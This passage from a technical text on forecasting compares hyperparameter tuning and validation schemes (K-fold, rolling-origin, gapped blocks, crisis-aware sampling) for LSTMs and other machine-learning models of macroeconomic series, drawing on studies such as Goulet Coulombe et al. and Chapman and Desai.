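Chan-Lau and Quach (2025) describe such a search in *Shock Propagation in LSTM Multivariate Time Series Systems*, a working paper from the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), an economic surveillance body in Singapore. They trained one LSTM on six quarterly US series and another on six monthly ones. For tuning, they used only the data from 1985 through December 2015, which cover 124 quarters or 372 months.

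For each LSTM, Chan-Lau and Quach ran 50 random trials and then 50 Bayesian ones. They set the window beforehand, using a criterion that balances a linear model's fit against its number of coefficients.

| Setting | Range searched | Quarterly LSTM | Monthly LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes per layer | 12 to 600 | 84 | 57 |
| Layers | 1 to 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Dropout rate between layers | 0 to 0.7 | no effect | no effect |
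| Step size | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.0032 | 0.0354 |
| Passes through the data | 300 to 1,000 | 800 | 300 |
| Window | fixed beforehand | 8 quarters | 14 months |

Both searches chose a single layer with fewer than 100 nodes, which is some evidence for small networks. The exact values they chose are less reliable. The monthly LSTM uses the fewest passes that the search allowed, so fewer might have scored better. The dropout rate has no effect in either network because dropout applies only between layers, and each network has only one.

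The quarterly LSTM has about 31,000 weights. Chan-Lau and Quach scored each candidate on four successive blocks of about 25 quarters, always training on the earlier blocks. The network therefore trained on only about 25 quarters in the first round, while the final network could use all 124. Settings that suit the smaller samples may restrict learning too much or too little on the full sample.

The four blocks together contain about 100 quarters. If the errors were independent and normal, the mean squared error for one series would have a standard deviation of about 14 percent of its mean. Averaging over six series reduces this somewhat, but the 2008 financial crisis probably increases it. The scores in the Bayesian phase were probably highly correlated, because the trials clustered around similar combinations of settings. The correlation limits the bias from picking the lowest score but makes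 the exact choice of 84 nodes more arbitrary.

On later data, Chan-Lau and Quach compared the LSTMs with vector autoregressions (VARs), linear models that predict each series from the past of all six. Over the full test period, the quarterly LSTM had a lower RMSE than the VAR for all six series, but the monthly LSTM had a lower RMSE for only two, so careful tuning did not guarantee an advantage.

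Part of the quarterly result may come from a weak benchmark. If the VAR used the same eight lags, each of its equations had 49 coefficients to estimate from 116 usable quarters. By the formula for linear regression, estimating them adds about 73 percent of the noise variance to the expected squared error. For a monthly VAR with 14 lags, it adds about 31 percent.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a smaller grid. Cutting 1,000 candidates to ten reduces the bias from 19 to 9 percent when the scores have a correlation of 0.9. The risk is that none of the ten suits the data. A forecaster can reduce this risk by varying one setting that controls overall complexity, such as the penalty strength, and keeping the rest fixed. Chi and colleagues note that validation and test accuracy usually differ little if the search is not too large and the economy has not changed much. A large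 gap therefore suggests a problem with one or the other, but does not show which.

Fixing all settings in advance removes the bias altogether if the values come from other data. Values from an earlier study of US inflation may already reflect a search over the same recessions. Fixed settings also cannot adapt to an unusual target or sample.

Another option is the one-standard-error rule, which selects the simplest candidate whose validation error is within one standard error of the lowest. Forecasters estimate the standard error from how much the error varies across parts of the validation sample. If the best candidate has errors of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 in five parts, the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.16. Dividing the standard deviation by √5 gives a standard error of 0.07, so the rule selects the simplest candidate with an error of at most 1.07.

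*The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (2021) tested the rule on penalized linear regressions. The estimated standard error was sometimes 50 to 100 percent too high or too low. The rule usually helped identify the relevant predictors, but it often made forecasts worse than choosing the model with the lowest validation error. The rule may suit a forecaster who wants a small, stable network more than one who wants the lowest expected error.

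The rule can also be too lenient when scores are correlated. With 60 validation months, the standard error of a single score is 18 percent, but the standard error of the difference between two scores with a correlation of 0.9 is only 8 percent. A better version calculates the difference in squared errors for each month and uses the standard error of the mean difference. The forecaster still has to define "simplest", and layer size alone is a poor measure of simplicity.

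When validation scores are too noisy to identify the best settings, a forecaster can average the forecasts of several near-best candidates instead of choosing one. For example, the forecaster could average the ten best combinations of settings, training each with several seeds. Adding a few months of validation data may then replace two or three of these combinations, but it can no longer change the whole forecast. Averaging requires more computing and includes some weaker networks, and the forecaster must also choose how many candidates to average.

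Forecasters can also average the settings themselves. In a simulation by Cawley and Talbot, using the median of the settings chosen on five separate samples gave a lower true error than choosing settings afresh on each sample. A macroeconomist has only one history, so medians across parts of it would probably help less. The median layer size and the median dropout rate may also work badly together.

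*Data-Driven Duration Management*, a 2026 study of bond-yield forecasts, divides the validation sample into five consecutive parts and penalizes networks with very large errors in any of them. This can rule out a network that is accurate on average but fails badly in one period. But the largest errors in a short period are few and noisy, so the penalty may add noise to the choice of network.

Nested validation corrects the reported accuracy. The forecaster sets aside one block of data, runs the entire search on the rest, and scores the selected model on the reserved block. Repeating this with other blocks measures the accuracy of the whole procedure, including its mistakes in choosing settings. Both the inner and outer splits have to train on earlier data and test on later data for the result to resemble real forecasting.

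Nested validation removes the optimistic bias from the score but does not improve the choice of settings. Its main drawback is the extra computation. With 100 candidate settings and five validation blocks, an ordinary search takes 500 training runs, and nesting it in five outer blocks raises that to 2,500. Each inner search also has less data, and the outer score is still an average over few months.

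McLatchie and Vehtari (2023) propose a correction that needs less computation in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*. They use the scores that ordinary cross-validation already produces to estimate how much of the winner's advantage is likely to be luck, much as in the formula with m(N). They warn that the correction relies on theoretical assumptions and offer a diagnostic for when it may be unsafe. They also point out that the bias is negligible when one model is much better than the others.

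### Dropping one validation year at a time

A forecaster can check how fragile a choice of settings is without training any new networks if the search saves every candidate's squared error in each validation month. The forecaster leaves out one calendar year, averages each candidate's errors over the remaining months, and notes which candidate has the lowest average. With ten validation years, repeating this for each year gives ten selections to compare with the original one.

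Suppose the validation sample has four calm years and one recession year. Network A has a mean squared error of 1.00 in each calm year and 1.50 in the recession, while Network B has 0.94 and 2.00. Over all five years, A has the lower average error, 1.10 against 1.15, and it still does if the forecaster drops any one of the calm years. Without the recession year, B has the lower average, 0.94 against 1.00. The choice of A therefore depends on one recession, and the forecaster has to decide whether the next recession is likely to resemble it.

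If the winning network changes, the next step is to compare the winners' current forecasts. If networks with 57 and 84 nodes both predict inflation of 2.3 percent, the choice between them does not affect the forecast. If one predicts 2 percent and the other 4, the forecaster should report both forecasts or average them.

A choice that stays the same after every deletion can still be wrong. With ten validation years, any two of the nine-year samples share eight years, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples. The check also keeps the trained weights fixed, whereas a stricter version repeats the whole search, including training, on a different validation period.

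*Recurrent Neural Networks with Linear Structures for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) selected network settings for each of two periods with different market conditions. The RMSE of the selected network rose from 28.2 in one period to 34.8 in the other. The selected layer size and window stayed the same, but the step size increased. A forecaster could then fix the layer size and window and average forecasts over several step sizes.

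## Ways to split a time series for validation

A validation scheme determines which months the network trains on and which months it is scored on. Scoring more months makes the result less noisy, but when the series is short, this usually means training the network on data from after the months it forecasts. A real forecaster never has such data, so the less noisy score may measure performance on an easier task.

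### The schemes on a twelve-month timeline

The table applies each scheme to twelve months of data and a network that forecasts one month ahead. Each month is one example, made up of that month's value and the earlier values used to forecast it. For each scheme, the table shows a typical split, the number of networks to train for each combination of settings, and the number of forecast errors in the validation score.

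| Scheme | Typical split | Networks | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single holdout | Train on 1–9, score 10–12 | 1 | 3 |
| Rolling origin, expanding window | Train on 1–6, score 7; train on 1–7, score 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Rolling origin, fixed window | Train on 1–6, score 7; train on 2–7, score 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Random K-fold, K = 4 | Score 2, 7 and 11, train on the other nine | 4 | 12 |
| Blocked K-fold, K = 4 | Score 4–6, train on 1–3 and 7–12 | 4 | 12 |
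| Blocked K-fold with a gap of one | Score 4–6, train on 1–2 and 8–12 | 4 | 12 |
| h-block, h = 2 | Score 6, train on 1–3 and 9–12 | 12 | 12 |
| hv-block, h = 1, v = 1 | Score 5–7, train on 1–3 and 9–12 | 10 | 30, most months three times |

A single holdout is cheap and never uses later data. It assumes that the last few months are typical of the months to come.

Rolling-origin validation also trains only on the past, but it tests the network at several dates. An expanding window keeps all earlier months, on the assumption that old data remain useful. A fixed-length window drops the oldest month each time it adds a new one, which makes sense if old data have become misleading. Neither version tests the network on the first six months, and the early networks have little data to learn from.

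Forecasters often move the origin by a block of months at a time to save computing time. *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series* (Schnaubelt, 2019) also describes a version that scores all later months at every origin. Recent months then count several times, but some of their forecasts come from networks trained only on very early data.

In rolling-origin validation, longer forecast horizons leave less training data. A forecaster at month t predicting h months ahead can train only on examples whose outcomes are already known, so the latest usable example has its origin at t − h. With a twelve-month horizon, this excludes the eleven origins immediately before t.

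K-fold cross-validation scores every month once, and each network trains on most of the sample. Ahrens, Hansen and Schaffer (2019) note in *lassopack* that the usual recommendation is five to ten folds, and that the forecaster has to standardize the data afresh within each training sample. Random folds scatter the scored months, so nearly every one has close neighbors in the training sample. Blocked folds keep the scored months together, so only those near the edges of a block have such neighbors. Both versions assume that the relation between predictors and target is the same in every period.

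Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, note that many methods process the series in order and cannot easily handle missing months. A recurrent network avoids this problem if each example includes a complete input window and the hidden state is reset for each window.

The last three schemes in the table leave a gap between training and scored months. Burman, Chow and Nolan proposed h-block validation in 1994, which scores one month at a time and drops the h months on either side from training. Racine showed in 2000 that this method can fail to find the true model even with unlimited data, and proposed hv-block validation, which scores 2v + 1 consecutive months at a time. Both methods require training almost as many networks as there are months. Babii and colleagues reduce the computation by scoring only a random selection of months, each with its gap. Blocked K-fold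 with a gap takes even less computation. All these schemes assume that a gap of h months makes the training and scored months nearly independent.

### Why K-fold can work for autoregressions

Training on later months does not always distort the score, even though it resembles look-ahead bias. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, showed that ordinary K-fold is valid for purely autoregressive models if their errors are uncorrelated and the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behavior stays the same over time.

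To see why, let e(t) be the unpredictable part of month t, with variance σ², and let d(t) be the difference between the network's forecast and the best possible forecast. The expected squared error is

σ² + E[d(t)²] − 2E[e(t)d(t)].

The first term is noise and the second is the network's inaccuracy. A fair score contains only these two. If the network has learned something about e(t) from its training data, the third term is positive and lowers the score.

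With random folds, the training sample usually includes the example for month t + 1, which has the value of month t among its inputs, so e(t) enters the training data. But the network is trained to match outcomes, and the errors in those outcomes are what make its forecasts differ from the best possible ones. If the errors of other months are uncorrelated with e(t), their products with e(t) average roughly zero, so the third term vanishes.

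A simple case shows how much depends on this condition. Suppose the inputs are nearly the same in three successive months, and a very flexible network forecasts the middle month with the average outcome of its two neighbors. Its expected squared error is

σ² · [1 + (1 + ρ₂)/2 − 2ρ₁]

where ρ₁ is the correlation between the errors of neighboring months and ρ₂ that between errors two months apart. A network that had learned the true relation and ignored the noise would have an error of σ². The table compares the flexible network's K-fold error with its error in real forecasting, where it can only average the two latest outcomes already known. Both are in multiples of σ².

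| Forecast errors | K-fold | Real forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| One month ahead, ρ₁ = 0.8, ρ₂ = 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Average over the next twelve months | 0.08 | 1.96 |

When errors are uncorrelated, K-fold correctly shows that the flexible network overfits. Petropoulos and colleagues likewise write that K-fold accurately estimates the prediction error of overfitted autoregressions, whose errors are uncorrelated.

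The case in the middle row can arise when a network has too few lags. If inflation depends on the past twelve months and the network receives only the latest one, the influence of the other eleven becomes part of the errors and makes them persistent. K-fold then lets the network train on months both before and after the one it predicts, and the estimated error is less than half the true error.

Forecasters can check for this problem by using a Ljung-Box test to see whether a model's errors are correlated over time. The R function that Caceres and Hyndman document in *CVar* runs K-fold cross-validation with random or blocked folds and reports this test, by default over 24 lags. R-bloggers' *cross validation for time series* (2016) explains that the function can be used with small neural networks that forecast a series from its own past values.

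The theorem does not cover most macroeconomic networks, because they also use other series as predictors. The same reasoning should apply approximately if no predictor's past values help to forecast the errors, but this condition is hard to meet with a hundred series.

### Overlapping targets

The last row of the table is the most worrying for macroeconomic forecasting. Because twelve-month targets overlap, forecast errors at neighboring origins have a correlation of 11/12 even if monthly shocks are independent and the network includes all the relevant lags.

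K-fold then gives the overfitted network an error of one-twelfth of the noise variance, which is lower than the error of a network that had learned the true relation. In real forecasting, the latest origin with a known outcome is twelve months old and shares no target month with the new forecast, so the overfitted network's error is almost twice the noise variance. A Ljung-Box test cannot distinguish a good network from a bad one here, because the errors of both are correlated by construction.

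In random five-fold validation, about two-thirds of the validation months have both neighboring months in the training sample. Using contiguous blocks helps, but many targets can still overlap with those in the training sample. If a block holds 24 forecast origins and the target covers twelve months, 22 of the 24 share at least one target month with a training example before or after the block. The overlap is small for origins deep inside the block, but only a gap between the block and the training data removes it.

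### The cost of a gap

Let L be the length of the input window and h the horizon, both in months. An example with its origin at month t uses months t − L + 1 to t as inputs, and its target extends to month t + h. Two examples share no months only if their origins are at least L + h months apart, so the forecaster has to drop the L + h − 1 origins between them.

With L = 24 and h = 12, the gap is 35 origins. Suppose there are 120 origins in five blocks of 24, and the forecaster scores the middle block, origins 49 to 72. The gap removes origins 14 to 48 and 73 to 107. That leaves 13 origins at each end, or 26 in all, instead of the 96 available without a gap. The other blocks are closer to the ends of the sample and lose less:

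| Scored origins | Training origins, gap of 35 | Training origins, gap of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–24 | 61 | 85 |
| 25–48 | 37 | 74 |
| 49–72 | 26 | 74 |
| 73–96 | 37 | 74 |
| 97–120 | 61 | 85 |

With the full gap, the five networks train on 44 origins on average, while the final network will train on all 120. The forecaster would be tuning the settings for a much smaller dataset, and would probably choose too few nodes or too strong a penalty.

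The right-hand column shows a compromise, a gap of h − 1 = 11 origins, which is just long enough that no training target shares a month with a scored target. The inputs of a training example just after the gap still include the outcomes of the scored months. By the reasoning for autoregressions, this does little harm if errors at least twelve months apart are uncorrelated. If the network leaves out something more persistent, such as a slow change in inflation expectations, its errors remain correlated across the gap and the score is still too good.

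A long sample leaves enough training data even with the full gap. With 720 origins split into blocks of 144, scoring the middle block with a gap of 35 on each side leaves 506 origins for training. The short gap is mainly useful for quarterly data, short national histories and very long input windows.

Gaps work poorly with random folds. In random five-fold validation, dropping the eleven origins on either side of every scored one would leave less than 1 percent of the sample for training. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, describe such a method and warn that it can leave too little data to fit the model properly.

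### When the relation changes

A gap between the training and validation blocks, however long, does not protect K-fold against a change in the economy. Suppose the effect of a standardized predictor on the target falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.5 over ten years. The average effects in the five two-year blocks are then 0.86, 0.78, 0.70, 0.62 and 0.54. A linear regression trained on several blocks estimates roughly the average of their effects. Its squared error rises by the square of the difference between this estimate and the true effect.

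If the decline continues, the effect will average 0.46 over the next two years. A model trained on all ten years estimates 0.70, so the change will add 0.24², or 0.058, to its squared error. The validation schemes give these figures for the same addition:

| Scheme | By block | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked K-fold | 0.040, 0.010, 0, 0.010, 0.040 | 0.020 |
| Rolling origin, expanding window from the third block | 0.014, 0.026, 0.040 | 0.027 |
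| Single holdout, last block | 0.040 | 0.040 |

All three methods understate the damage, K-fold most of all. When K-fold tests on the middle block, it trains on earlier data, where the effect is stronger, and later data, where it is weaker, and the two differences cancel out. The rolling-origin errors rise from block to block, a clear sign that the model is getting worse. The K-fold errors don't show this, because they are as large in the first block as in the last.

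Rolling-origin validation also lets the forecaster compare training windows. With a fixed window of two blocks, the addition is 0.014 in every scored block and would remain 0.014 over the next two years. The forecaster would therefore see that a shorter window suits this target.

Schnaubelt tested the schemes on simulated series in which such changes occur, generating 1,000 series of 10,000 observations from each process. The models, which included a feed-forward network with one hidden layer of ten nodes, forecast one step ahead from five lags. Schnaubelt used eight validation schemes to estimate the network's error on the first 80 percent of each series. Every scheme except the single holdouts used ten splits, and the rolling schemes started with 40 percent of the data. Schnaubelt then compared the estimates with the actual error on the last 20 percent.

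The table gives the root-mean-square difference for the network, in percentage points of the target's variance. Lower numbers mean a more accurate estimate.

| What changes over time | Holdout, last 10% | Random K-fold | Blocked K-fold | Expanding window | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Mean jumps | 10.8 | 16.0 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Coefficients shrink steadily by 10% | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
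| Coefficients jump | 8.7 | 13.3 | 12.7 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Coefficients rise and fall in cycles | 6.7 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 5.5 |

K-fold estimates forecast error most accurately when the process is stable, and also when the coefficients move in cycles, because later data then resemble earlier data. When the coefficients change permanently, schemes that train only on past data do better. Random K-fold does especially badly when the mean jumps, because the training data include months next to each scored month, which are already at the current level. Adding a gap of five observations to blocked K-fold made almost no difference, as expected for one-step forecasts with enough lags.

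The simulated series are more than ten times as long as a monthly macroeconomic history. Losing training data reduces accuracy more when the history is short, which favors K-fold. Schnaubelt explains the results by the same trade-off. Training on distant periods adds an error that more data cannot remove, while the error from training on fewer observations shrinks as the sample grows.

### Earlier comparisons

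Part of the disagreement over K-fold comes from the series that researchers used. Bergmeir and Benítez (2012), in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, compared K-fold with a single holdout on stationary series. They found that K-fold gave steadier error estimates and that ignoring the order of the data did no practical harm, though they recommended the blocked version. Bergmeir and colleagues later simulated 1,000 series from each of three stationary processes. Each series had only 200 values, about the length of a quarterly macroeconomic series. K-fold was again more accurate than a single holdout, as long as the model was correctly specified.

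Cerqueira and colleagues object that these comparisons favored K-fold, because it averaged over several folds while the forward-looking method used only one forecast origin. They compared both kinds of method on 62 real series from different fields, using several origins for the forward-looking methods. The methods that preserve time order gave the most accurate estimates on these series, although K-fold still worked on stationary simulated data. According to *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021), a holdout repeated over several randomly chosen periods gives the best estimates for non-stationary series.

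Schnaubelt found a similar pattern in daily returns of S&P 500 stocks from 1990 to 2015. Random K-fold was the least accurate scheme, and the difference from the rolling schemes was about 10 percent of the estimated error.

These studies measure how well a validation scheme estimates a model's error, not how well it helps choose settings. A scheme that underestimates every candidate's error by 10 percent still ranks the candidates correctly, while an unbiased but noisy scheme may not. This may be why Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares found no validation method much better than the others at picking the best model.

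### K-fold, rolling origins, AIC and BIC in macroeconomic forecasts

*How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on choosing settings for macroeconomic forecasts. It compares forecasts from the same models with their settings chosen in four ways. The forecasts cover five US series at horizons of 1, 3, 9, 12 and 24 months: industrial production, the unemployment rate, consumer price inflation, housing starts, and the difference between the ten-year Treasury yield and the federal funds rate. They run from January 1980 to December 2017, which gives 456 months for every target and horizon.

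Goulet Coulombe and colleagues trained the models on an expanding window of FRED-MD data starting in 1960 and chose the settings again every two years. Their K-fold method used five folds. Their forward-looking method, a form of rolling-origin validation, scored forecasts only on the last 25 percent of the data available at the time.

The other two methods, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), need no held-out data. They add a charge for complexity to a measure of fit:

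AIC = n · ln(s²) + 2k

BIC = n · ln(s²) + k · ln(n)

where n is the number of observations, s² the mean squared error on the training data and k the number of coefficients. The forecaster picks the model with the lowest value. With 240 months, each coefficient costs 2 under AIC and about 5.5 under BIC, so BIC chooses smaller models.

All four methods can tune an autoregression or a factor model. For these linear models, the table shows how the out-of-sample R² changes when another method replaces BIC. R² is the share of the target's variance that the forecasts explain. The changes are in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses.

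| Method | All linear models | Own lags only | Own lags and factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-fold | −0.04 (0.80) | +0.24 (0.41) | −0.31 (0.71) |
| Rolling origin | −1.35 (0.80) | −1.26 (0.41) | −1.44 (0.71) |
| AIC | −0.51 (0.80) | −0.37 (0.41) | −0.65 (0.71) |

K-fold and BIC did best on average and were nearly tied, while rolling-origin validation did worst. Its disadvantage is statistically significant at the 5 percent level within each group of models, but not when the two groups are pooled. The disadvantage is also small. For a model that explains 30 percent of the variance, losing 1.35 points of R² raises RMSE by about 1 percent. By contrast, making the model nonlinear improved R² by as much as 23 points for some targets.

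The effects differ between recessions and normal times, which the averages don't show. In recessions, compared with BIC, K-fold improved the autoregressions by about 3.2 points and AIC improved them by about 2.8, while rolling-origin validation made almost no difference. Rolling-origin validation made the factor models about 4 points worse in recessions, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

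Goulet Coulombe and colleagues then compared the two validation methods on all the models that used both, including penalized linear regressions, kernel ridge regressions, random forests and support-vector regressions. On average, K-fold was at least as good as the other method for almost every target and horizon. The exceptions were housing starts and the 24-month horizon in models with many predictors, and inflation in models that used only past inflation.

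Most of the disadvantage of rolling-origin validation in forecasting industrial production, unemployment and the interest-rate difference came from recessions. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues suggest that the best settings depend on the state of the economy, with small models better in expansions and larger ones in recessions. A validation sample that covers only recent years may consist almost entirely of an expansion. In January 1990, for example, the most recent 25% of the data began in July 1982 and contained only five recession months. K-fold averages over all earlier recessions, so the settings it chose changed more slowly between rounds of tuning.

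This explanation fits Schnaubelt's simulations, where K-fold did well when changes came in cycles. Recessions recur, so a forecaster who tunes on the whole history can prepare for the next one. After a permanent change, such as a new monetary policy regime, tuning on recent data would work better.

### Whether the result carries over to networks

This comparison of tuning methods included no neural networks. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues considered it practically infeasible to choose a network's design by cross-validation repeatedly over 38 years, and used networks only to check their findings on nonlinearity.

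The good result for K-fold is surprising at the longer horizons, where the targets overlap and the theorem of Bergmeir and colleagues does not apply. The overlap probably did little harm to the linear models because they had too few coefficients to fit each month from its neighbors. A wide network with a weak penalty can fit months this way, so K-fold without a gap could favor overfitted networks even though it worked well for autoregressions and factor models. Random forests and kernel methods are also flexible enough to do this, but K-fold still did well for them on average, which is some reassurance.

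BIC is no real alternative for networks, because the number of weights is a poor measure of how flexible a penalized network is.

There is little direct evidence for neural networks. Schnaubelt's network had ten nodes and five inputs, and the simulations tested how well validation estimates error, not how well it chooses settings. Chung's recession networks and the LSTMs that Chan-Lau and Quach described in 2025 were larger and used real macroeconomic data. Both studies tuned their networks on rolling blocks, so their results do not show whether K-fold would have led to better forecasts.

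### Choosing a scheme

The schemes differ greatly in how many forecast errors they provide. The table is calculated for 720 monthly forecast origins. The third column gives the standard deviation of the validation score as a share of its true value, if the errors are independent and normally distributed. The last column shows roughly how many separate twelve-month periods the scored months cover.

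| Scheme | Errors | Noise in the score | Separate twelve-month periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout, last 10% | 72 | 17% | 6 |
| Rolling origin over the last 25% | 180 | 11% | 15 |
| Rolling origin over the last 60% | 432 | 7% | 36 |
| K-fold | 720 | 5% | 60 |

A single short holdout gives too few forecast errors to choose among many settings, especially at long horizons. Rolling-origin validation has the same weakness if it covers only the end of the sample. Starting it earlier helps, but the first networks then have less data to train on. Retraining every month for 432 months requires training 432 networks for each combination of settings. Moving the origin a year at a time reduces this to 36.

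K-fold cross-validation gives the most validation errors to evaluate, but it tends to hide instability over time. Random folds hide it most, because each network trains on data from every period and each fold's score mixes good years with bad ones. Blocked folds show which periods had large errors, but a network trained on the years after a change will still forecast it better than any forecaster could have at the time.

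A forecaster can use blocked K-fold, with a gap of at least h − 1 origins, to narrow a long list of settings to a handful, then test those few with rolling-origin validation and list the errors by period. If the rolling test reverses the ranking, the relation between the predictors and the target may have changed, or the rolling score may be noisy. Averaging the forecasts of the remaining candidates is then safer than relying on either ranking.

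## Crisis periods inside and outside the validation sample

The validation scheme also determines whether a forecaster has scored a network on a crisis before relying on it. In the United States, 128 months passed between the end of a recession in June 2009 and the next business-cycle peak in February 2020. A forecaster who tuned a network at that peak on the previous ten years of data would not have scored it on any recession months. If the validation sample had reached back to 2008, a few months of the financial crisis might have determined which network the forecaster chose.

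### When validation covers only calm years

A validation sample without large shocks cannot distinguish between networks that differ only in their response to such shocks. Suppose two networks forecast output growth from an index of financial conditions that stayed between −2 and 2 throughout the validation sample. Within that range, the networks make identical forecasts, which fall by 0.5 percentage points for each unit that the index falls, so their validation scores are also identical. Below −2, the first network's forecast continues to fall at the same rate, but the second's falls by 1 point per unit. If the index drops from 0 to −10 in a crisis, the first network's forecast falls by 5 points and the second's by 9.

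In practice the networks would also differ a little in calm months. Signals are weak then, so strong penalties tend to score well, but they also mute the response to a crisis. Validation on calm years can therefore lead to a network that reacts too little to a large shock.

### When three months decide the choice

Suppose a validation sample has 117 calm months and three crisis months. Network A's forecasts are off by 1 in each calm month and by 10 in each crisis month. Its squared errors add up to 417, of which the crisis contributes 300, or 72 percent. Network B's forecasts are off by 1.1 in each calm month and by 8 in each crisis month. B's mean squared error is 2.78, which is 20 percent lower than A's 3.48, although B is less accurate in 117 of the 120 months.

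B may well be the right choice for a forecaster who cares most about large errors, but the evidence for it is thin. B would still have the lower mean squared error if its crisis errors were 9.5 instead of 8, so errors 5 percent smaller than A's in three months would outweigh errors 10 percent larger in the other 117. The standard error of A's score is about 41 percent of its mean, compared with 13 percent for 120 independent, normally distributed errors. The 41 percent figure still understates the uncertainty, because the three months belong to one event.

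### Months from 2008 in a validation sample for 2020

Chapman and Desai (2022), in *Macroeconomic Predictions Using Payments Data and Machine Learning*, designed a validation scheme at the Bank of Canada to address the first problem. They estimated annual growth in Canada's monthly GDP, retail sales and wholesale sales before the official figures, which appear about two months late. They added 18 payment series as predictors, giving the value and number of transactions in each of nine streams, such as debit-card purchases, checks and large transfers between banks.

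The study compared five machine-learning models: a penalized linear regression, support vector regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a feed-forward network. Gradient boosting adds small decision trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The training data covered the 166 months from March 2005 to December 2018. The test sample covered the 24 months of 2019 and 2020, ten of them from March 2020 onward.

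An ordinary expanding window validates on successive months, so most of its validation blocks would have contained no crisis. Chapman and Desai instead drew 24 months at random from October 2008 to December 2018, so most draws include a few months of the financial crisis. To score a combination of settings, they predicted each drawn month with a model trained only on earlier data. They did this for five random draws and kept the settings with the lowest average RMSE.

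The validation samples were still much calmer than the test sample. If the crisis affected 12 of the 123 months available, a draw of 24 months contains 2.3 crisis months on average, and about 6 percent of draws contain none. The validation task also differs from forecasting in 2020. A model predicting October 2008 could train on at most 43 months, none of them in a severe recession. By 2020, the models had at least 166 months to train on, including the financial crisis.

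Chapman and Desai report that the average RMSE across validation folds was 10 to 15 percent lower with random sampling than with the ordinary expanding window. They do not compare the two schemes on the test sample, so the study does not show that random sampling improved nowcasts in 2020.

The two averages are also hard to compare because they depend on how the crisis months fall across the folds. Suppose there are five folds of 24 months, and the forecast error is 5 in ten crisis months and 1 in every other month. The average RMSE is 1.46 if one fold contains the whole crisis and 1.73 if each fold contains two crisis months, an 18 percent increase with the same forecasts. Spreading the crisis across the folds raises the average in this example, so it does not explain the reported fall.

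The appendix compares the five models on the test sample. The table gives their RMSE relative to a factor model that also used the payments data, for nowcasts made the day after the month ended.

| Target | Penalized linear | Support vector | Random forest | Gradient boosting | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.96 | 1.41 | 1.11 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Retail sales | 0.89 | 1.27 | 1.07 | 0.85 | 1.02 |
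| Wholesale sales | 0.96 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

Gradient boosting performed best for GDP and retail sales, and the neural network performed best by a wide margin for wholesale sales. The network chosen for GDP had only three hidden nodes and did almost as well as gradient boosting. For retail sales, the network did slightly worse than the factor model. With 24 test months, these differences between targets are weak evidence about which method is generally best.

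Chapman and Desai used gradient boosting for their main results because it performed most consistently in these test comparisons. Its RMSE was 36 to 40 percent lower than that of a linear regression without payments data. The reduction was 14 to 27 percent before the pandemic and 34 to 37 percent during it. These figures combine the effects of the new data, the different model and the validation scheme, and the model was chosen using the test results.

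### The pandemic recession in the United Kingdom

Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović (2021), in *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, used another method to include a crisis in validation, K-fold cross-validation on the whole history. They built a database of 112 monthly UK series, added 19 US series, and forecast 12 UK indicators one to three months ahead. The data began in 1998. The pseudo-out-of-sample exercise began in January 2008 and ended between September and November 2020, depending on the indicator. They retrained every model each month on an expanding window.

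They also chose the settings again each month, using the Bayesian information criterion for the autoregression and factor model and K-fold cross-validation for the machine-learning models. By 2020, the validation sample therefore included the financial crisis. The difficulty of this test depends on how the folds were drawn. With random folds, a model scored on one month of the crisis has usually trained on the neighboring months. With blocked folds, a model scored on the crisis may have trained on no recession at all, because the data contained only one before 2020. From spring 2020, the pandemic months entered both training and validation.

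The neural network had hidden layers of 32 and 16 nodes, fixed in advance because tuning the whole design on so few observations was difficult. K-fold cross-validation was used only to choose between two step sizes and two penalty strengths. With just four combinations, validation had little influence on how the network would react to an extreme shock. The forecast was the average of five training runs.

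The table shows RMSEs relative to an autoregression for forecasts one month ahead, calculated from the published ratios of mean squared errors. "Before" covers 2008 to 2019, and "2020" covers the pandemic months up to November at the latest.

| Model | Housing costs, before | Housing costs, 2020 | Producer prices, before | Producer prices, 2020 | Consumer credit, before | Consumer credit, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
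| Lasso | 0.57 | 4.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.31 |
| Ridge regression | 0.89 | 7.67 | 1.11 | 1.73 | 0.93 | 1.19 |
| Random forest | 0.91 | 3.14 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Macroeconomic random forest | 1.10 | 0.73 | 1.06 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Neural network | 0.94 | 2.85 | 1.16 | 1.27 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The macroeconomic random forest fits a small linear regression within each group of similar months instead of taking their average. The version used here includes six past values of the target. For housing costs, it was the least accurate of the five models before the pandemic and by far the most accurate in 2020. A forecaster choosing on data up to 2019 would have picked the lasso, whose error then rose to more than four times the benchmark's.

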